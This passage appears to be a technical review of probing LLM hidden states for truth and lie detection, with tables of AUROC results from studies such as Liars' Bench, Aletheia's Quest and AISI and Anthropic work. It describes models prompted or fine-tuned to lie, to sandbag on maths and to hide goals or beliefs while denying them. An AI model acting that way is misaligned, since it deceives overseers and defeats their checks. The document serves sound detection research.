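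Answer-anchored cases are hard to interpret as knowledge. "Columbia" is the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another, so a probe whose output doesn't depend on the question can't be checking whether a bare name is correct. It may be relying on which names tend to appear in wrong answers. A longer answer can restate the question and so be true or false by itself, in which case a classifier trained on the answer's text would be a sensible control. Question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects and more accurate answers, so a probe might be detecting the model's familiarity with the subject. Luo and colleagues didn't run a text baseline on either the questions alone or the answers alone.

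They did compare the probes with scores from the model's last layer. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-v0.3:

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.455 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.528 |
| Best score from answer-token probabilities | 0.606 | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.871 | 0.773 | 0.681 | 0.544 |
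| Probe | 0.874 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.736 |

On PopQA, a single logit-based score that requires no training nearly matched the probe. The probabilities of the answer tokens, which don't preserve the overall level of the logits, did much worse. A probe's lead can therefore depend on which output score a researcher chooses. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the probe stayed well ahead of all the alternatives.

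Kazei's 24.9-point margin for Llama 3.2 3B also comes from PopQA. For the version of that model without instruction training, Luo and colleagues report 0.910 for the probe and 0.809 for the lowest logit. The two studies use different measures, and Luo and colleagues' probe sees the answer. Even so, the 10-point gap suggests that Kazei's margin could be considerably smaller if the baseline were a score from the last layer.

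### Control tasks and untrained models

Question baselines test whether the text is enough to predict the labels, while control tasks, with their random labels, test how much a probe could achieve by memorising. The original experiments in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* show how much this can differ between two probes. Hewitt and Liang trained both on the same hidden states to label words as nouns, verbs and so on:

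| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units made it more selective, but dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help.

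For truth probes, the random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across statements, such as a country. A probe that predicts these labels on held-out statements can recognise the country, which can raise its accuracy on truth when the folds aren't grouped by country. The same test would suit ConfabQA, with one random label per template.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, unlike for any natural language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real labels. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. One reason is that hidden states already encode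 which word is present, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

Another kind of baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture as the real one but random weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used this baseline for truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B, with statements about which class an animal belongs to. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights. Shuffling a trained model's weights, as in the LLaMA-2-13B experiment with accuracies below chance, serves a similar purpose but keeps the overall distribution of weights.

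This shows that the probes depended on something the model learned in training, at least on that one dataset. But training also teaches a model which words usually occur together, so a probe that detected only plausibility would also beat the untrained model by a wide margin. An untrained model is probably a weaker baseline than word counts for predicting correctness from a question, because its random layers scramble the words that a text classifier can use directly.

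## Adding hidden states to log-probabilities in one classifier (2026)

A probe that is no more accurate than a likelihood baseline can still detect something the baseline misses. Comparing their accuracies would not show this. To find out whether hidden states add anything to the model's outputs, a researcher has to train one classifier on both and compare it with a classifier trained only on the outputs.

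### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Here are two invented tests on 100 statements each. The numbers for the probe that is ahead come from the earlier worked example.

| Statements | Probe and likelihood tied | Probe ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 56 | 63 |
| Only the probe right | 15 | 15 |
| Only the likelihood right | 15 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 14 |
| Probe's accuracy | 71% | 78% |
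| Likelihood's accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| Joint classifier's accuracy | 80% | 78% |

When the probe and the likelihood are equally accurate, they disagree on 30 statements. The joint classifier can use the confidence of each, and it classifies 24 of the 30 correctly. When the probe is more accurate, the joint classifier gives the probe's answer in all 23 disagreements. The likelihood is right in 8 of those, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 15, so adding the likelihood does not improve on the probe alone.

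Adding hidden states to the likelihood raises accuracy by 9 points in the test where the probe alone ties with the likelihood, and by 7 points in the test where the probe alone beats it by 7. A tie is therefore no evidence that hidden states lack information beyond the likelihood.

### Conditional information

Let $Y$ be the label, $H$ the hidden state and $L$ the likelihood features. The chain rule for mutual information splits what $H$ and $L$ jointly reveal about the label into two parts:

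$$I(Y; H, L) = I(Y; L) + I(Y; H \mid L)$$

The last term, the conditional information, is what the hidden state adds once the likelihood is known. Splitting the total in the other order and rearranging gives

$$I(Y; H \mid L) = \left[\,I(Y; H) - I(Y; L)\,\right] + I(Y; L \mid H)$$

The bracket is the margin, measured in information instead of accuracy. The final term is the information the likelihood adds to the hidden state, which can't be negative. So if hidden states carry more information about the label than the likelihood does, they must add information that the likelihood lacks. If the margin is zero or negative, they may or may not add any.

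To estimate the conditional information, a researcher trains a classifier $q_L$ on the likelihood features and another, $q_{HL}$, on those features plus the hidden state, then measures how much the log loss falls on held-out examples:

$$\hat I(Y; H \mid L) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log q_{HL}(y_i \mid h_i, l_i) - \log q_L(y_i \mid l_i)\right]$$

Log loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Log loss can reveal added information that leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose $q_L$ gives a true statement a probability of 0.6 and $q_{HL}$ gives it 0.9. Both classifiers are right, but the log loss on that statement falls from 0.51 to 0.11.

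Neither classifier is likely to be optimal. A poor $q_L$ makes the hidden states look more informative than they are, and an overfitted $q_{HL}$ makes them look less informative. The estimate can be negative, which is a sign of overfitting, since an extra variable can't remove information.

### Usable information

Mutual information assumes unlimited ability to decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even if nobody can read them. Probing has the same problem in a stronger form. The model computes both its hidden states and its likelihoods from the text, so once the text is known, neither adds any mutual information.

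The paper solves this by counting only the information that a chosen family of classifiers can use. For linear probes, it replaces the true uncertainty about the label with the lowest expected log loss that any linear classifier achieves. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly non-linear way. In the four earlier statements about Paris, for example, whether the ending is likely and whether the statement contains "not" together determine whether it is true, but no weighted sum of the two does.

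Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) turned this into a method in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on the baseline features joined to the representation, and another on the baseline features joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. Their motivating example is a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words aren't, so a probe on this representation alone would score below one that sees only the word. But a probe that sees both would get the part of speech of ambiguous words from the representation.

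Hewitt and colleagues measured how much each layer of ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors, revealed about parts of speech. In an ordinary comparison, the lower layer revealed 0.20 bits more than the word vectors, and the upper layer 0.16 bits more. When the measurement was conditioned on the word vectors, the layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Half of the apparent loss from the lower layer to the upper was therefore information that the word vectors already contained. The same method works for truth probes if likelihood features replace the word vectors.

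### When extra features hurt

A joint classifier has thousands more weights to fit than one that uses only likelihoods. In an unregularised logistic regression with many more examples than features, each useless feature raises the held-out log loss by about $1/(2n)$ nats on average, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Eight useless features add about 0.04 nats with 100 examples, as do 256 useless features with 3,000 examples. The formula does not apply to 4,096 features and 80 examples, where the classifier can fit any labelling.

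Regularisation helps, but a uniform penalty may also shrink the weight on the one likelihood feature among thousands of others. A safer method for small samples is to reduce the hidden state to a single number, the probe's out-of-fold log-odds $s(h)$, and fit

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\, s(h) + \beta\, \ell + c$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability. This has only three parameters. The scores have to be out-of-fold because a large probe's scores on its own training statements are nearly perfect, and the second fit would learn to trust them far too much. The whole procedure then needs an outer set of test folds, and the paired tests described earlier can compare its predictions with those of the likelihood alone.

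### Which probabilities the last hidden state determines

When a prompt asks whether a statement is true, the log-odds of "true" over "false" are a weighted sum of the numbers in the final (normalised) hidden state at the position where the model predicts its answer. A linear probe on that state could learn the same weights, so with enough data it should at least match P(True). With 100 examples it may do worse, because it has to estimate weights the model already has.

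This holds only if the probe and P(True) use the same position in the same prompt. A probe on the full stop of "Paris is the capital of France." takes its input before the model is asked whether the sentence is true, so P(True) can reflect later computation.

None of the terms in a sentence's total log-probability comes directly from the last state, the one over the full stop. That state determines the probabilities of whatever follows the sentence. The probability of the full stop comes from the state over "France", and that of "France" from the state over "of". Later layers can pass forward information about how surprising the earlier words were, but they don't have to preserve the total. Adding a sentence's likelihood to a final-layer probe can therefore help even when there is plenty of data.

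### Lie detection with nested levels of access

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a nested comparison to test what outside auditors gain from access to a model's internals. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labelled as honest or as lies, and cover Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asks whether one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is true. A wrong answer counts as a lie when the model was told to deceive, and the honest replies are all correct.

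The classifier begins with word counts from the question and reply, compressed to 128 numbers each, plus their lengths. The next level adds eight numbers about the reply:

- the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities;
- the mean and maximum entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they were;
- the share of tokens with a probability above 0.5;
- the log-probability of ending the reply where it ended;
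- the logarithm of the reply's length.

The remaining levels add hidden states averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers, starting with layers near the output and moving towards the input. At each level, Goyal and colleagues freeze the existing parts of the classifier, train a small network on the new features and the question, and fit a weighted sum of all the parts' outputs. They keep transcripts of the same statement together in the training-test split and in the five folds used to choose the settings.

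These are averages over the four models for the largest probe:

| Information available | Log loss, 3,000 transcripts | AUROC, 100 transcripts | AUROC, 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.461 | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Plus eight log-probability numbers | 0.412 | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Plus hidden state at 97% depth | 0.204 | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Plus hidden state at 95% depth | 0.187 | 0.934 | 0.984 |
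| Plus four more, down to 20% depth | 0.183 | 0.941 | 0.993 |

The log-probabilities add about 0.05 nats over the text alone. The first hidden state adds another 0.21 nats (0.30 bits), and the other five add only 0.02 nats combined. A logistic regression refitted on all the features at once gives similar AUROCs, so the pattern doesn't depend on freezing the earlier parts.

The layers near the input may contain more information than the small gains from the deeper levels suggest. These layers entered last, and under the chain rule, shared information is counted toward whichever features enter first. Their networks also had little left to learn from, because the classifier's log loss on its training transcripts was already down to 0.046 after the first hidden state, compared with 0.204 on test transcripts. With all the hidden states, the gap was wider, at 0.002 on training transcripts and 0.183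 on test transcripts. An AUROC of 0.993 means the ranking is almost perfect, so much of the remaining log loss probably comes from a few confident mistakes, and recalibrating the classifier might reduce it.

### More transcripts shrink the gap

Adding the first hidden state raises AUROC by 0.197 with 100 transcripts and by 0.077 with 3,000. The gain shrinks because the classifiers without hidden states improve much more with extra labels. On average, classifiers without hidden states still do slightly worse with 3,000 transcripts (0.904) than classifiers with one hidden state do with 100 (0.924).

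Mistral is an exception. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 0.883 with log-probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, and 0.849 with a hidden state and 100 transcripts. At 3,000 transcripts, log-probabilities raised Mistral's AUROC by 0.086, and the first hidden state raised it by 0.078. On Qwen, the gains were 0.029 and 0.112, respectively. The gain from adding hidden states to log-probabilities thus varies a lot between models.

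Extra features did little harm on this kind of lie, even with few examples. With 100 transcripts, adding the eight log-probability numbers lowered Gemma's AUROC from 0.791 to 0.788, and adding the last hidden state lowered Mistral's from 0.899 to 0.896. Goyal and colleagues limited the harm by compressing the hidden states, keeping each new network small and starting it from the previous level's predictions. Results varied most for Qwen with the smallest probe and 100 transcripts, where the AUROC with one hidden state had a standard deviation of 0.131 across random starts.

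### The instruction to deceive

The 0.21 nats may come from information about the system prompt in the hidden states, rather than from anything the model represents about honesty or truth. Goyal and colleagues left the system prompt out of the classifier's text features, but the model processed it before producing the hidden states. Every lie followed an instruction to deceive, so a probe that detected only that instruction would catch every lie and misclassify only the honest replies in which the model ignored the instruction. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly reflect the system prompt. The log-probabilities come from the same run and could reflect it too, but eight summary numbers probably preserve less of the prompt than a hidden state does.

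The eight numbers are also a weak summary of what the model can output. The dataset includes a statement for a model only if the model answered it correctly under at least four neutral prompts. If an auditor could ask the model about the statement again without the instruction to deceive, comparing the new answer with the original reply should catch nearly every lie without any hidden states. The result shows that hidden states add a lot to these eight numbers, but not that they add anything to the model's best available answer.

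### Lies of a different kind

Conditional information depends on the data as well as on the features. When Goyal and colleagues applied the trained probes to other kinds of lies without refitting them, the average AUROC with full access and 3,000 transcripts fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by choosing a different letter from the one it gives under neutral conditions:

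| AUROC | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.411 | 0.455 | 0.530 |
| Plus log-probabilities | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| Plus all hidden states | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 |

Adding hidden states removed about half of the improvement from log-probabilities for Llama and most of it for Mistral, which left both probes at about chance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight log-probability features are less specific to one kind of lie, while the many dimensions of the hidden states let a probe overfit to the lies in its training data. The replies are single letters, so the log-probability features mostly reflect how sure the model was of its choice, and a model may well be less sure of a letter it wouldn't normally pick.

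Hidden states helped in other settings. When models lied by denying that they knew an answer, going from text alone to full access raised the AUROC from 0.405 to 0.678 for Mistral and from 0.628 to 0.870 for Qwen. For Llama, it rose only from 0.539 to 0.559.

Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average AUROC on new kinds of lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at the levels that included hidden states, but raised it by 0.033 at the level with only text and log-probabilities. The effect varied widely between models. On the multiple-choice lies, the extra transcripts lowered Mistral's AUROC by 0.157 and raised Qwen's by 0.067. So a large information gain in cross-validation on one kind of lie can disappear or reverse on another.

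### Grammaticality

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the combination in the other direction, adding log-probability to a probe. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained linear probes to tell the originals from the copies in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On three collections of English sentences written to test grammar, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than per-token log-probability did.

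Adding log-probability to the probe's input gave no consistent improvement, which resembles the invented test in which the probe is ahead. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (rank correlations from 0.09 to 0.47), but weakly correlated scores don't necessarily complement each other. Log-probability also varies with rare words and unusual meanings, which can weaken the correlation without adding information about grammar.

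Wang and colleagues also used linear regression to predict per-token log-probability from only the hidden state at the last token. The regression explained between 51% and 68% of the variance, depending on the model. The last state thus keeps a good deal of information about the whole sentence's likelihood, and the part the regression couldn't recover evidently contained little that helped with grammar.

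These results don't show that log-probability would add nothing to a truth probe, because a false sentence such as "The Earth is flat" can be grammatical. Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, which is closer to truth. The probes did worse than log-probability, but they had been trained on grammar, so this doesn't show that the hidden states lacked information about plausibility.

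### How many logits count as the output

The conditional information also depends on how much of the model's output goes into $L$. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three models that process both images and text a picture, and asked whether it contained a particular object. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture, either from hidden states or from the logits for the first word of the answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial scenes of coloured shapes:

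| Input to the probe | Colour of the object (balanced accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Two logits, "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Logits for all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| About 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The hidden state appears to hold a great deal that the output lacks if the output means only the two answer logits. With a few dozen logits, that advantage disappears for the object's colour, but for the number of other objects it remains even against several hundred. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained separate probes on the hidden state and the logits instead of one probe on both, so these results don't directly measure how much information the hidden state adds to the logits.

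They also tested attributes of images, not the truth of statements, so it is unclear whether a truth probe's advantage over P(True) would shrink in the same way. Testing this would take many labels. In two of their tasks, accuracy began to level off only at about 5,000 queries. With 100 labelled statements, a classifier trained on several hundred logits could therefore overfit as badly as a probe.

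## Lie detectors tested on new kinds of lies (2025–2026)

The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on new kinds of lies. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 examine this drop more closely. Several compare probes with a second language model that reads a transcript and judges whether it contains a lie.

### Lies and beliefs

In most of this work, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken, not lying, when it says so. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Liars' Bench establishes a belief by questioning the model several times with no pressure to lie. If the answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and labels a later response that contradicts it as a lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that Liars' Bench sorts lies by the model's reason for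 lying and by the subject of the belief, which can be the model itself.

The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. In EleutherAI's example, a model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg answer counts as a lie, although nobody would be fooled.

Researchers also disagree about what a model must know for a false statement to count as a lie. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from the grammaticality study) count it as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it was temporarily confused. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) require the model to know at the time that the statement is false. The stricter definition gives a fairer test of probes, because a probe can't find a contrary belief that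 the hidden states don't represent at that moment.

Both definitions make it hard to show that a probe detects something the model can't output. Repeating the neutral question that established the belief would catch nearly every lie, as in the study by Goyal and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can detect in some setting. These tests are still useful for an auditor who has a single reply and can't get the model to answer honestly.

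### Lies from prompts and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on two kinds of lies. To elicit prompted lies, they gave 31 open models (2 billion to 1 trillion parameters) system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying about trivia. The prompts included direct instructions, pressure and role-play. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

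The trained lies came from 13 models, fine-tuned from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, that each hide a belief or behaviour. One kind believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another kind deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. The detectors had to separate denials of the hidden behaviour from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age.

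The four detectors use different evidence:

- **Judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's written reasoning and its reply, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.
- **Unrelated questions.** After the reply, the researchers ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A logistic regression uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each one.
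- **Instruction-pair probe.** Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this probe in 2025. It trains on the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, with the end of each statement cut off.
- **Did-You-Lie probe.** The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe uses the hidden state at the "yes" or "no".

The training data for the Did-You-Lie probe include lies that the model then admits and lies that it then denies. A "no" can therefore follow an honest reply or a lie, so the probe has to use more than the answer word. The instruction-pair probe, by contrast, trains on statements that stop before the words that would make them true or false, so it can succeed by detecting the instruction.

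| Median score | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

All four detectors tended to catch prompted lies better in more capable models. Only the judge did well on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

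Cooney and colleagues warn that the way they verified beliefs favours the judge. They built the training data from transcripts in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The judge might do much worse on a model that held the belief without writing it down, but such a model would not have met their standard for verification.

Reasoning alone is also weak evidence of belief, because the fine-tuning could have just taught the models to write it. Cooney and colleagues therefore gave some of the models new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. Of the models that hide a belief about gender, those based on Qwen 3.5 acted on it in 60% of cases and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence than earlier studies offered for most of their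 trained models. If the models in those studies had come to believe what they said, or had only learned a reflex, a probe would have been correct not to classify their statements as lies.

The drop on trained lies has at least two causes. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt instead of fine-tuning to make the Qwen models hide a belief about gender, the instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy near chance. They evidently don't work well on this type of lie, whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its drop.

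### The Aletheia's Quest baselines

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, determined the public rankings. EleutherAI published the baseline scores. EleutherAI's account comes from a team that led for most of the month with a judge-based method, so it isn't a neutral source on how useful judges are.

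These are averages over the three model families:

| Baseline | Iris, AUROC | Notus, AUROC | Mean AUROC | Mean balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.512 |
| Model evaluates itself | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Mean probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 | 0.538 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 | 0.555 |
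| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.502 |

The judge beat every probe on average, but nearly all of its lead came from Iris. On Notus, all six baselines were close to chance. EleutherAI thinks Iris was too easy, because the judge had almost solved it before the competition began. The probes' performance also varied greatly between models. On Iris, for example, the follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.989 for Qwen and 0.479 for Nemotron.

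### Thresholds that don't transfer

On Iris, the mean probe had an AUROC of 0.950 for Qwen but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635, because its threshold was wrong for these replies. For example, a threshold that is far too high could catch 27% of the lies and flag no honest replies, which gives (0.27 + 1)/2 = 0.635. One that is far too low could give the same score by catching every lie but flagging 73% of the honest replies. On the same replies, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.500.

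A simple model gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost this way. Suppose that the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUROC of 0.950 corresponds to $d \approx 2.33$ and a best balanced accuracy of about 0.88. By this estimate, the threshold cost the mean probe about 24 points.

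The same calculation changes how to interpret the results on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of replies to everyday requests. In the simple model, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest replies gives 0.54. The instruction-pair probe's 0.52 is therefore roughly what such a strict threshold would produce. The two probes had the same median AUROC, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher balanced accuracy may mostly reflect a threshold that happened to suit the new lies better.

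Setting a threshold on honest replies alone requires no examples of lies. But it keeps false alarms at 1% only if honest replies in the new setting get similar scores to the everyday ones. Labelled lies from the new setting would give a better threshold, but an auditor looking for an unknown kind of lie doesn't have any.

Mistakes in setting thresholds can also inflate results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, whereas the detector averages scores over a whole reply. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

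### What the judge already knows

An outside judge can detect some lies without any evidence from the model it is judging. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges still distinguished the lies from the true replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

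The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's. Qwen 3.5 9B's success or failure on a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared questions the judge could answer correctly only with each other, and did the same for those it could not, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from chance. Language models train on much of the same text, so their knowledge tends to overlap.

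An auditor who has a judge with an AUROC of 0.96 has little reason to add a probe with an AUROC of 0.75, unless the probe is much cheaper to run or catches lies that the judge misses. To find out whether it catches such lies, the auditor would have to combine the two in one classifier, as with log-probabilities. EleutherAI's combined detector scored 0.945, compared with 0.926 for its judge-based method alone, but this is weak evidence about probes because most of the added information came from the model's output probabilities when it reviewed its own transcript. The detector used a probe only when a transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

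But the judge's success doesn't show that internal knowledge is absent. One of the fine-tuned Gemma models claimed that Somalia is a type of pasta. The judge's own knowledge would be enough to catch this lie, whether or not Gemma's hidden states marked the claim as false. If they did, a probe could correctly detect the lie from them too.

Probes could become more useful where the judge can't know the truth, such as when a stronger model lies about a difficult result or about its own goals. The Iris results don't test this, because Iris apparently consists mostly of facts that the judge could check.

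### Asking the model about its own lies

Wang and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested lie detection in five settings without using labelled examples from those settings. In two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave false answers, either under pressure or after the user implied a harmful purpose. The other three used models fine-tuned to hide a skill, a secret instruction or a goal. The researchers quoted each transcript back to the same model and asked whether it contained false statements. This self-classification had an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method they found raised the average to 0.88 by first fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of honesty and then asking it in a special "honest-only" format.

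Their truth probes did less well. They trained a probe on Claude Haiku 3.5 with honest and dishonest instructions, using the configuration closest to that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and tested it on lies told in role-play. It scored 0.696, compared with the 0.964 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for Llama 3.3 70B. When they used only the last token and tried many layers and regularisation strengths, the best score rose to 0.816. This isn't comparable to the 0.82 average over five settings, because it is the highest of many scores on one set of lies. The probes did poorly on the model with a hidden goal, and Wang and colleagues didn't test them in all five settings.

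They also found evidence that the probes were missing information. In one setting, the model picks a wrong multiple-choice option after the user implies harm. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into recurring components, found a component in Haiku 3.5 that tracks the correct option. A detector based on this component had perfect accuracy in this setting, so the hidden states held enough information to catch these lies.

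In Aletheia's Quest, models asked to evaluate themselves reached an AUROC of only 0.513. The prompt's wording may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues got better results by quoting the transcript than by asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. EleutherAI got useful answers from Qwen 3.5 27B by presenting its conversation as another model's, but this didn't work for Gemma or Nemotron.

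In the next Anthropic study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. Fine-tuning made these detectors far more flexible than a linear probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in their training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting without training. Training on more kinds of lies didn't help.

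How well training transferred depended on how similar the lies looked. Training a model to recognise false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped it recognise deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training, but some of that could be agreement between two language models, because GPT-5 made the final labels.

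The labels are uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role. If so, some of the "lies" are sincere, and a detector trained on them would learn to recognise a change of role.

### Personas that believe false things

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested role-play directly. They gave three models 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a character from *1984*, and asked questions on which the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts. They defined a lie relative to the model's default belief, which they established by sampling five answers from the ordinary assistant. A flat-earther persona that denies the Earth is round is therefore lying,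 even if the denial fits the role.

In the first test, every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could classify every answer correctly by detecting the persona. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, which removes this cue.

They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows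 the instruction.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where values below 0.5 mean that a probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful:

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (instruction-pair) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question (Did-You-Lie) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
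| Honest and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Same, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once both answers followed the same persona prompt, so much of their earlier success probably came from the prompt. The reversals resemble those of truth probes on negated statements. On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4. The other scored 0.956, but it was reversed on the first test, where it scored 0.196.

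The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data also include questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. On these questions, the false answer follows the instruction and receives over 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two candidate answers. A probe that tracked likelihood or compliance would fail on them, so training pushes the probe away from tracking either.

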